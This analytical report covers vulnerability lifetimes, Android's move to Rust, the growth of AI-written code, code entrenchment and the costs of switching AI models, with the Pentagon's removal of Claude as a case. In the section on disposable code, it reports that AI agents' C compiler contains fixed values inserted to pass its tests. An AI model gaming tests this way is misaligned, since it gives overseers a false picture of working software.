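The explanation has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that the time between a flaw's introduction and its removal follows an exponential distribution with an average of *λ* years. After *t* years, the share of the original flaws that remains is

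*e*^(−*t*/*λ*).

Google calculates that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code if vulnerabilities last as long as they do in Android and Chrome's underlying code, and 3.4 times fewer if they last as long as a 2022 study found in open-source software. These ratios imply average lifetimes of 2.5 and 4.1 years, so half of any group of vulnerabilities would disappear in about 1.7 or 2.8 years.

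If programmers add *n* flaws a year and each lasts *λ* years on average, the total eventually settles at *nλ*. For example, a program that gains 100 flaws a year with an average lifetime of 2.5 years will eventually contain about 250. If new code then adds no more of these flaws, about 34 will remain after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Google simulated a more gradual change, a ten-year transition to safe languages in a codebase that doubled in size every six years. Memory-safety vulnerabilities still fell sharply by the end, although the amount of unsafe code had grown.

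Android's record is broadly what this model predicts.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | — | Below 20% |

Google notes that the number rose slightly in 2023 despite the overall decline. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) puts the 2024 projection at roughly half the 2023 total. The 2025 share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

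The fall is a little too fast for new languages alone to explain. If Android's programmers had stopped adding memory-safety flaws in 2019, the model would predict about 30 discoveries in 2024 with the shorter average lifetime, or 66 with the longer one. The projected number was 36, even though programmers were still adding unsafe code. In Vander Stoep's figures for Google's own Android code, C++ grew far more than Rust until 2022, and Rust moved slightly ahead only in 2025. Google suggests that its other work on the safety of old code may have helped. Android is therefore strong evidence that a large system can become much safer without a complete rewrite, but weaker evidence about how much the choice of language contributed.

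The share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety can also fall while their number rises. Google fixed 216 Android vulnerabilities of all kinds in November 2026 (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). If a fifth of them involved memory safety, that would be about 43 in one month, more than Google projected for the whole of 2024. The two counts are not directly comparable because the monthly bulletins include components from chipmakers. Yearly numbers of memory safety vulnerabilities for 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence than the share.

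Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its Rust code has 0.2. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which the team caught before release, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code because it is newer. But even if the true Rust rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

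InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's engineers rewrote the image library giflib in Rust. Chrome's developers have also replaced the components that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. All of these components handle files that a stranger may have written. Google therefore replaces the most exposed old components and leaves most of the rest.

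### Flaws that survive for decades

AI models have found vulnerabilities in code that people had examined for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an Anthropic model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. Anthropic's coding tool also found a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

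Google's model predicts that a few flaws will survive to an old age, so finding old flaws does not by itself contradict it. The table shows how many of 10,000 flaws introduced at the same time would remain under this model.

| Years since introduction | Average lifetime of 2.5 years | Average lifetime of 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,353 | 2,941 |
| 10 | 183 | 865 |
| 20 | 3 | 75 |
| 27 | 0.2 | 14 |

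An operating system or browser can accumulate thousands of flaws over its history, so a few very old ones would be unsurprising, at least assuming the longer lifetime, but large numbers of 20-year-old flaws would be harder to explain.

Data from Linux suggest that old flaws are more common than a simple exponential curve implies. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* summarises Jenny Guanni Qu's analysis of 125,183 bugs, which went undiscovered for a median of 0.7 years and an average of 2.1. An exponential distribution with that average would have a median of about 1.5 years and would leave 9% of bugs undiscovered after five years, but the actual share was 13.5%. Easy bugs disappear sooner than the curve predicts and difficult ones last longer, so extrapolating from the early decline overestimates how quickly developers find the rest.

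Qu's data cover bugs of all kinds, many of them harmless to security. They also include only fixed bugs from about 20 years of records, so they could not show a lifetime much longer than that, such as the 23-year-old flaw's.

Vulnerability lifetimes also vary between projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that, in packages that language-model projects depend on, the median time between a vulnerability's introduction and its disclosure was 56.2 months. That is well over twice the half-life implied by Google's data for Android and Chrome. An owner therefore cannot assume that five-year-old code is as free of vulnerabilities as Android code of the same age.

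Google compared the number of known flaws per line in old and new code, while Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic looked for unknown flaws, mostly in heavily audited C and C++ programs. They chose those programs partly as a hard test for the model, since the easy bugs were already gone. Their results show that serious flaws remain in old code, but not that old code has as many per line as new code. Running the same model with equal effort on old and new parts of the same program would give a fairer comparison.

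Google's evidence has a similar weakness because it counts only flaws that someone has found. If old code contains many flaws that people and earlier tools could not detect, it will seem to have fewer than it does. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that private research groups, government contractors and brokers have spent more than two decades looking for flaws in mature programs. Attackers may have known for years about some flaws that seemed new in 2026.

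The same paper warns against judging a flaw's importance by its age. A 20-year-old mistake in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old one that anyone can reach over the internet. The FFmpeg flaw was old, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Its history also partly supports Google. The original mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, so leaving the code alone would have been safer.

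The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Most vulnerabilities are probably in new or recently changed code, so writing new code in safe languages is very worthwhile. Old code probably has fewer vulnerabilities per line, but there is a lot of it, and an attacker may need only one. If defenders use AI to find and fix old flaws sooner, *λ* falls and the code improves faster.

That improvement in Android depends on people looking for flaws, programmers fixing them and phones receiving the updates. The 23-year-old system that helps run US dams and power plants has hardware, software and an operating system that suppliers no longer support. Its flaws do not become rarer as it ages, and AI makes them easier for attackers to find. Android's record is therefore not a reason to postpone replacing systems like this.

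## How fast unverified AI-written code is accumulating, and whether it will last

If most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, as Google's data suggest, it matters how much new code people are adding. AI has greatly increased that amount since 2024, and very little AI-written code comes with a proof.

### What the companies count

The usual estimate in 2025 was that AI wrote 25–30% of new code at large technology companies, the range that *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* gives for Google and Microsoft. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has now reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

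| Company | Share written by AI | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 | Contributions to the company's code |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that engineers approved |
| Snap | At least 65% | April 2026 | New code |
| Microsoft | 20–30% | April 2025 | Code in some projects |

The Anthropic figure comes from the company's stock-market filing, which 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) summarises. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives the figures for Snap and Microsoft, and Microsoft has not updated its number since. In June, WireByte's *AI tools claim high percentage of code generation* (2026) put the AI-written share of OpenAI's merged production code, meaning code accepted into its products, at about 80%. Meta has set targets, such as having agents assist with 55% of code changes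 in certain groups, which is easier to achieve than having AI write 55% of the code.

Industry-wide shares are lower and less certain. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers that found AI had written 26.9% of production code in early 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. Programmers surveyed by the software company Sonar put the share at 42%, but that figure includes code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

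The total amount of code matters more than AI's share of it. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer contributes more code in three months than in eleven years at the 2024 pace. Some of this code presumably replaces code written a few weeks earlier.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has also grown quickly. Programmers there propose changes through pull requests, which a reviewer can accept or reject. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million that September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and up to 275 million in September.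 Excluding the agents' drafts, there were about 90 million in March and perhaps 165 million in September. Agents therefore seem to be adding to human work more than replacing it, though GitHub cannot detect every agent.

### How often the code is wrong

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI-written and human code after release. Xia and Miller followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. After adjusting for differences between projects and file types, they estimated that agents' lines needed bug fixes at 1.51 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16). A security scanner also flagged serious weaknesses in the agents' code 1.51 times as often per line (1.33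 to 1.70).

The result for bug fixes depends partly on how researchers identify fixes. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the result changed with the method of classification. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for doubtful cases, and the resulting labels closely matched one author's own on a sample of 100 changes. The scanner result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guessing a programmer's intentions, though scanners raise false alarms and miss many flaws.

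Controlled tests suggest that the security gap between AI-written and human-written code depends on the model. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) gave models real problems reported on GitHub and confirmed by hand any vulnerabilities that the solutions introduced. Llama 3.3, an older open model, introduced 135, while the developers who solved the same problems introduced 12. On a smaller set of problems, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers 2. Those numbers are too small to show whether GPT-5.4 nano is worse than the developers, but a gap as large as Llama's seems unlikely.

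Even a much better model could add more flaws each year if the amount of code grows faster than the rate of flaws per line falls. If a company produces 45 times as much code and the rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the company adds 4.5 times as many flaws a year as before. To keep that number constant, the rate would have to fall to a forty-fifth.

Human review does not grow as fast as AI-written code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that after adopting agents, firms took longer to review changes and sent back a larger share for revision. Some projects respond by skipping review. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to human code.

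### How new code could become hard to replace

Flaws that people can find and fix don't make a program permanent. For the timing argument, it would be worse if AI-written programs became, within a few years, as hard to replace as the federal tax systems.

The tax agency lost its knowledge of those systems over decades, as programmers retired. With AI-written code, there may never have been anyone who understood it. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every change a model proposed without reading it, although he took more care over code that mattered to him. A model can explain later what such a program does, but writing a specification requires knowing what the owner wanted, and a model cannot recover that if nobody wrote it down.

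Agents may also make a system more tangled. *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a vendor's finding that unmanaged agents working on legacy systems used the firm's own code less than 60% of the time. If they wrote their own versions instead, the firm may have several routines that do the same job slightly differently.

Tests offer less protection when the same model writes both the tests and the code. Suppose a library charges a fee when a book is more than 30 days late, and the model misreads this as 30 days or more. It writes a program that charges the fee on day 30 and a test that expects it to, so the test passes. If the model misreads 5% of requirements, a program with 1,000 functions will contain 50 such errors. The model could miss all 50 if it repeats its misreadings when writing the tests, while an independent tester who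 also misreads 5% would repeat at most two or three and catch the rest.

Other programs may then come to depend on the mistakes. For example, a function might return a list of patients that happens to be in alphabetical order, and a second program might rely on that order to search the list. Engineers later install a verified version of the function, whose specification requires every patient to appear exactly once but doesn't mention order. If the new version returns the patients in a different order, it is still correct, but the second program breaks. This is an example of Hyrum's law, the principle that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of a program.

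Small differences of this kind already seem to cause trouble. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four frontier models on tasks that built on earlier changes. The models failed more often when an agent had written the earlier change than when a person had, and the clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle drift in its behaviour. The experiment did not test people building on agents' code, who might do better or worse.

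### Modernising COBOL

AI could free an organisation from its old COBOL code but leave it dependent on a new program that nobody can specify. De Moura, who works at Amazon's cloud division, says the division used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, and at that rate rewriting that much code would cost $40 billion. Projects of this size therefore make sense only if AI does the work for a tiny fraction of that price.

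Moving to a newer language eases the shortage of programmers that GAO described, but it does not by itself establish what the program must do. For example, COBOL drops extra decimal places when it stores a result, unless the programmer adds the word "ROUNDED". If a bank's COBOL program calculates interest of $2.347, it stores $2.34, while a translation that rounds to the nearest cent would store $2.35. The difference averages half a cent per calculation, or about $50,000 a month for a bank that makes ten million such calculations monthly.

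The old code cannot show whether the bank meant to round down or a programmer forgot a word in 1975. The answer may be in a contract or regulation, or only in the memory of someone who has retired. Engineers can catch the change in rounding by running both programs on the same records and comparing the results. But this method treats every quirk of the old program as correct, and it covers only the records they try. They may end up with a program that more people can read but that is no better specified than the original.

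A modernisation project is also the cheapest time to write a specification, because engineers are already using models to work out what each part of the program does. With a specification, the owner can have the new program verified later. Owners who ask only that the new program's results match the old one's will have spent the replacement budget without getting a specification, and they may keep the new program for decades.

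### The case for disposable code

Entrenchment may matter less if AI makes programs cheap enough to throw away. De Moura reports that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents a line. On this view, an owner who dislikes an unverified program in 2030 can ask a model for a verified replacement, even if nobody understood the original. Some code is already disposable. Voege, a software engineer quoted by Michigan Public (2025), calls AI "great for writing little tools that you'll use once and then throw away".

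But regenerating a program requires a description of what it must do. Anthropic's agents had an unusually good one, since many existing programs show what a C compiler should accept and produce. Even so, de Moura says their compiler contains fixed values inserted to pass its tests and will not work in general. If the only full description of a hospital's billing rules is the billing program itself, the hospital cannot safely throw that program away. Owners can safely discard code only if a specification exists outside it, and if that specification is precise, they are also in a good position to ask for a proof that the code meets it.

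Several things would remain even if new code were free:

- **Data formats.** The new program must read twenty years of records, including those that the old program wrote incorrectly.
- **Interfaces.** Other organisations' programs expect messages in the old form, and their owners may have no reason to change them.
- **Certifications.** A regulator that approved one version of a medical device's software may want to examine its replacement, so regenerating the software often could mean repeating the review often.
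- **Habits.** Staff know where to find things on the old screens, as typists knew QWERTY.

In the earlier worked example, replacement stopped being financially worthwhile after about 7.8 years. If rewriting code makes up 20% of the cost of replacement, *R*, and AI reduces that part to nothing, replacement stays worthwhile for about one more year. If rewriting code makes up 80%, it stays worthwhile for about eight more years. Nobody has published a breakdown of *R* for a typical hospital or bank, so it is unclear whether the disposable-code argument is nearly right or nearly irrelevant.

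Frequent regeneration also weakens security, because each new version loses the benefit of age. At the rate flaws decline with age in Android, a program that nobody changes for five years keeps about 14% of its flaws. If the owner regenerates it every year and each version starts with as many flaws as the first, the share never falls below 67%. A proof would remove this disadvantage for the properties it covers, since each new version could come with its own proof.

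### What studies of code lifetime show

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. It found no sign that people were changing or deleting AI-written code sooner than human code, as they presumably would if it were already disposable. By the end of the study, people and agents had changed about 35% of human lines, 24% of lines from agents that a developer supervises, such as GitHub's Copilot, and 38% of lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Within the same projects, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code, and the supervised agents' code lasted longer.

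These percentages give each pull request equal weight, which can greatly affect the result. In the study's example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line has equal weight, but 1% if every pull request does. In the real data, the advantage of supervised agents was no longer statistically significant when every line had equal weight.

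Their later paper tried 88 combinations of such choices. Supervised agents' code almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Xia and Miller also found no significant difference in how quickly agents' and people's lines changed.

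So far, developers keep AI-written code about as long as their own. This counts against the idea that code has already become disposable, at least in established open-source projects. But throwaway tools like Voege's rarely enter such projects. The studies also cover only code from before June 2026, so they don't show what people do with the cheaper and better models released since.

Code that lasts a long time isn't necessarily entrenched either. A line may survive because it works well, or because people are afraid to change it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow whole programs for several years and record when owners replace them, what the replacement costs and how many other systems depend on each one. If code is becoming disposable, we would expect owners to replace programs more often as models get cheaper, including programs with many dependents. If it is becoming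 entrenched, we would expect them to keep patching the programs that others depend on and replace only the isolated ones. Researchers should also check whether replacements keep the old data formats and interfaces, because an owner can rewrite a program every year and still be unable to change those.

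## What it costs an institution to change its AI model or agents

A hospital can keep a program for decades, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it usually can't keep a rented AI model that long. Providers switch old models off, and every program that calls a retired model then fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put a model's life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Some of the American tax and health systems described earlier have lasted more than 50 years. Because customers have to change AI models often, the replacement cost, *R*, is easier to observe for these models than for older software.

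### What has to change besides the model

An institution normally builds a lot around an AI model. It writes prompts (standing instructions) and connects the model to internal records and tools. It may also run the model as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps and keeps notes between them.

Model gateways and open protocols make it easier to change models or agents. A model gateway is software that sends requests to any of several models through one interface. An open protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), sets a common format for connecting models to tools.

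| Component | What a migration involves | What gateways and protocols remove |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and cloud commitments | Ending one contract, agreeing another, moving data | Nothing, though a gateway makes it easier to run two suppliers during the change |
| Prompts and tests | Testing the new model and rewriting prompts that fail | Most changes to the program's calls, but not the testing or rewriting |
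| Stored memory | Exporting histories and notes for the new model to read | Little, unless the institution stores the memory itself |
| Connections to tools | Reconnecting each tool and granting permissions | Most of the connecting code, but not the permissions |
| Security approvals | Reviewing and certifying the new model | Nothing |
| Staff skills | Learning the new model's typical mistakes, or relearning a task that AI had taken over | Nothing |

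A common protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), can greatly reduce the number of connectors an institution needs. Linking 3 models to 20 tools separately takes up to 60 connectors. With a common protocol, it takes one for each model and each tool, or 23, and a fourth model adds one connector instead of up to 20. The institution must still decide what the new model may read and change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) counts setting up MCP, including its credentials and access policies, among the costs that keep customers with American AI companies, but says customers will bear these costs if the price difference is large enough.

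*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) warns that a coding agent may build one company's services into a program before the developers have picked a supplier.

### When a provider retires a model

Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved programs off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim corrected the totals for the errors they found. An estimated 82% of migrations came after the model's shutdown date.

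A late change doesn't always mean an outage. The checkers classed 40% of genuine migrations after shutdown as repairs to live products and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. But some failures were hard to notice, including one in which a program hid the error and identified every animal as a golden retriever.

Most of the code changes were small.

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
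|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

A customer that has fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on its own data, has to repeat that training on the replacement. The figures suggest that *R* grows as institutions give models more to do, though 63 lines of code is still a small job. The figures exclude testing, approvals and retraining, which probably cost a hospital or bank far more than the code.

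Only 3% of the migrations took place in programs that already used a gateway or something similar. These migrations needed a median of 20 new lines of code, compared with 8 in programs without a gateway. Larger applications are presumably more likely to have gateways, so the comparison doesn't show how much work a gateway saves. Of the migrations in programs with gateways, 70% were also late.

Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. About 89% of migrations off Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%, but it depends heavily on that OpenAI service. When OpenAI retired a model with 183 days' notice, 97% of migrations were still late.

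Commercial migrations involve more checking. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint moved a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month off Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Verint has had to replace its model about once a year. It ruled out many candidates over bias, privacy, licensing or cost before testing their answers. Two open models from OpenAI then failed because they could not reliably produce the output format the rest of the product needed.

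Comparing the remaining models was difficult because the automatic grader made mistakes. On Verint's own test questions, it accepted about 90.5% of correct answers, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, the share the grader accepts is

*o* = 0.905*p* + 0.375(1 − *p*).

A 5-point difference between two models' grades therefore corresponds to a true difference of 5/0.53, or about 9.4 points, if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this correction, which also accounts for the uncertainty from having only a small number of human-checked answers.

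Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that included files. On Verint's own questions, Qwen answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model (90% interval 4 to 16), and it cost less. The old prompt worked about as well on Nova as any rewritten version. Verint got a better system, but the company had two years of experience with the product and a working model to compare against.

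Migrating prompts to a new model takes less effort with practice. At the company Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months, and a structured process later reduced that to a couple of weeks, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

### How well prompts, agents and memory transfer

In a controlled experiment, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned prompts for each of 11 models and tried them on the others. On average, a model was 1.4% less accurate with a prompt tuned for another model than with its own ordinary prompt. The tuning was therefore mostly wasted after the switch, but it did little harm to average accuracy. However, about one answer in ten changed, which an institution would miss if it checked only the average.

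Some cases are also far from the average. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a shortened prompt made for one Qwen model failed on all five other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

Agents also depend on a harness, the software that presents tools to the model, controls what stays in its working memory and handles its errors. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested harnesses for agents that repair security flaws. A harness built for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 percentage points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5. Gemma gained more, 32.2 points, with its own harness.

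Other experiments found less dependence between models and harnesses. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness tuned with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still improved the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points. *SWE-Serve* (2026) compared model makers' own harnesses with a neutral one on 53 engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved 75.5% of the tasks with the neutral harness, compared with 73.6% and 69.8%, respectively, with their makers' harnesses. A customer who chooses a neutral harness may therefore give up little or no performance. But *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tested 66 combinations of models and harnesses, found that the best choice changes with the task, so a customer can't simply copy someone else's choice.

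An institution with good tests can find and repair these losses. In *Reinforcement Building*, it took only a few hundred training attempts to build a harness. Most customers are less prepared. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's data mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

Moving an agent's memory to another provider costs less than it may seem. Providers keep a processed copy, or cache, of a long conversation and charge little to reuse it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) moved a history of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) between providers and found that the first request to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. That is a one-off cost, since the new provider then has its own cache, and it was 44% less than the old provider charged to process the same history from scratch.

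A new model may use an agent's memory differently from the old one. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) put agents with stored state under pressure and found that they still complied 97.1% of the time with the best of three models and 93.8% with the worst. That 3.3-point difference may not matter for an agent that drafts letters, but it could for one that handles patients' records. Stored preferences seem easier to move. *Don't Start Over* (2026) passed them through a chain of five models without making the predictions less accurate.

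### How often organisations change supplier

IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of the 1,000 executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics in early 2026 said it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model. But an executive quoted by VKTR, a trade publication, calls the technical cost "insignificant" because models now have such similar interfaces. Both could be right, since changing six lines of code is easy and the surveyed executives were presumably thinking about everything else that switching involves.

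Few organisations leave their AI provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. In Kim's data, only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider.

Low switching rates don't prove that switching is expensive, because satisfied customers also stay. The leading company can lose market share even when few customers switch. Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* explains that firms tend to add suppliers instead of replacing them. A company whose model has stronger guarantees could therefore win new work from customers who keep their old model for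 existing work.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to remove Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that many of its staff wanted to keep. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department insisted on "any lawful use". The dispute was about these terms, not Claude's performance, so the removal is a rough natural experiment in what it costs to change models.

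| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that military contractors may do no business with Anthropic |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California blocks the wider measures but lets the department stop using Claude |
| 10 September | A senior official reports that about 90% of the move is complete on classified systems |
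| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain by two votes to one |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The two courts considered different legal powers, so both decisions could stand. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's announcement, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the removal order and the appeal. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge called the measures "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

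In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because the platform used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff delayed the switch in the hope of a settlement, and others went back to doing tasks by hand in Excel.

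The work went faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research, as saying that by 10 September Maven had been running on other models for months. Seven months after the order, and about a month after the 180-day limit, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, in a report carried by Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration's replacement projects take more than 12 years on average.

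The change was easier than it might be elsewhere because OpenAI, Google and xAI already sold rival models, and the department could order its staff to hurry. Claude was also less deeply embedded than an autonomous agent would be. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, as saying that the department used it more like a chatbot on top of existing software. A source close to Palantir said in the same article that replacing the model was simple. The slow parts were the connections, the security reviews and the users' habits. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

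It is much less clear whether the replacements work as well. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that, using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to security restrictions on the military platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those restrictions seem to have mattered more for this user than the choice of model.

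### Which kind of lock-in would block a better-guaranteed system

An institution may be locked in to a vendor, to a particular model, or to delegating a task to AI at all. Suppose somebody offers hospitals an assistant in 2030 with a proof that it cannot show one patient's records to another. Each kind of lock-in would have a different effect on whether a hospital adopted it.

Lock-in to a model is unlikely to stop the hospital from moving to one with better guarantees, because providers retire models often. Each retirement is a chance to choose again, whereas the owner of an old tax system may get such a chance once in decades. But a hospital that reacts only after its model has stopped working will probably take whatever its provider recommends. The main exception to these forced changes is a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, since it can keep that model as long as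 it likes.

Lock-in to a vendor matters if a rival offers the proof. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a determined institution can leave its vendor in less than a year, but few hospitals will be ordered to. If the existing vendor offers the proof, its customers may get it in an ordinary upgrade.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model in which a vendor gains less by reducing a risk when switching is expensive, because customers who discover the risk can do little about it. Kim's data fit this model, since customers whose programs had broken were no more likely than others to change provider.

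Lock-in to delegation becomes a problem if the guaranteed assistant can do less than the unguaranteed one. It might handle appointments and prescriptions, for example, but not free-text letters from other hospitals. Let *L* be the total loss from tasks the new system cannot do. Replacement then pays only if

*C* + *R* + *L* < *sB*,

where *C* is the cost of proof and *sB* the hospital's share of the avoided losses. While the hospital still has clerks who can deal with the letters, *L* is roughly the cost of their time. Once those clerks have left and nobody else has learned the work, *L* includes hiring and training people, and perhaps months of unread letters. Cheaper proof and easier switching reduce *C* and *R*, but neither restores a lost skill.

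Delegation therefore seems the most likely of the three to keep an institution from adopting a system with better guarantees, although there is much less evidence about it than about changing models. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so it never had to find out whether its staff could manage without any. Some staff returned to Excel, which an official called wasteful, but they still knew how to do the work. Claude had been available on classified networks for less than two years. After ten years of delegation, an institution's staff might no longer know how.

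*L* also depends on how engineers provide the guarantee. If they add a verified check around the existing model, the model can keep doing most of its work, so *L* may be small.

### Rules that lower switching costs

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers, and many hosted AI models probably count as such services. The Act also applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU, according to Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. Customers have to give at most two months' notice. The provider must then allow a 30-day transition, which it can extend if technically necessary, and then give customers at least 30 days to retrieve any remaining data, according to Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime*. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from that date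 they may not charge for it.

The act does less to help customers get a new system working. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads it as requiring only providers of basic computing infrastructure to help ensure that exported data works at the new provider. A customer could therefore receive all its agents' notes and prompts for free and still have to adapt and test them.

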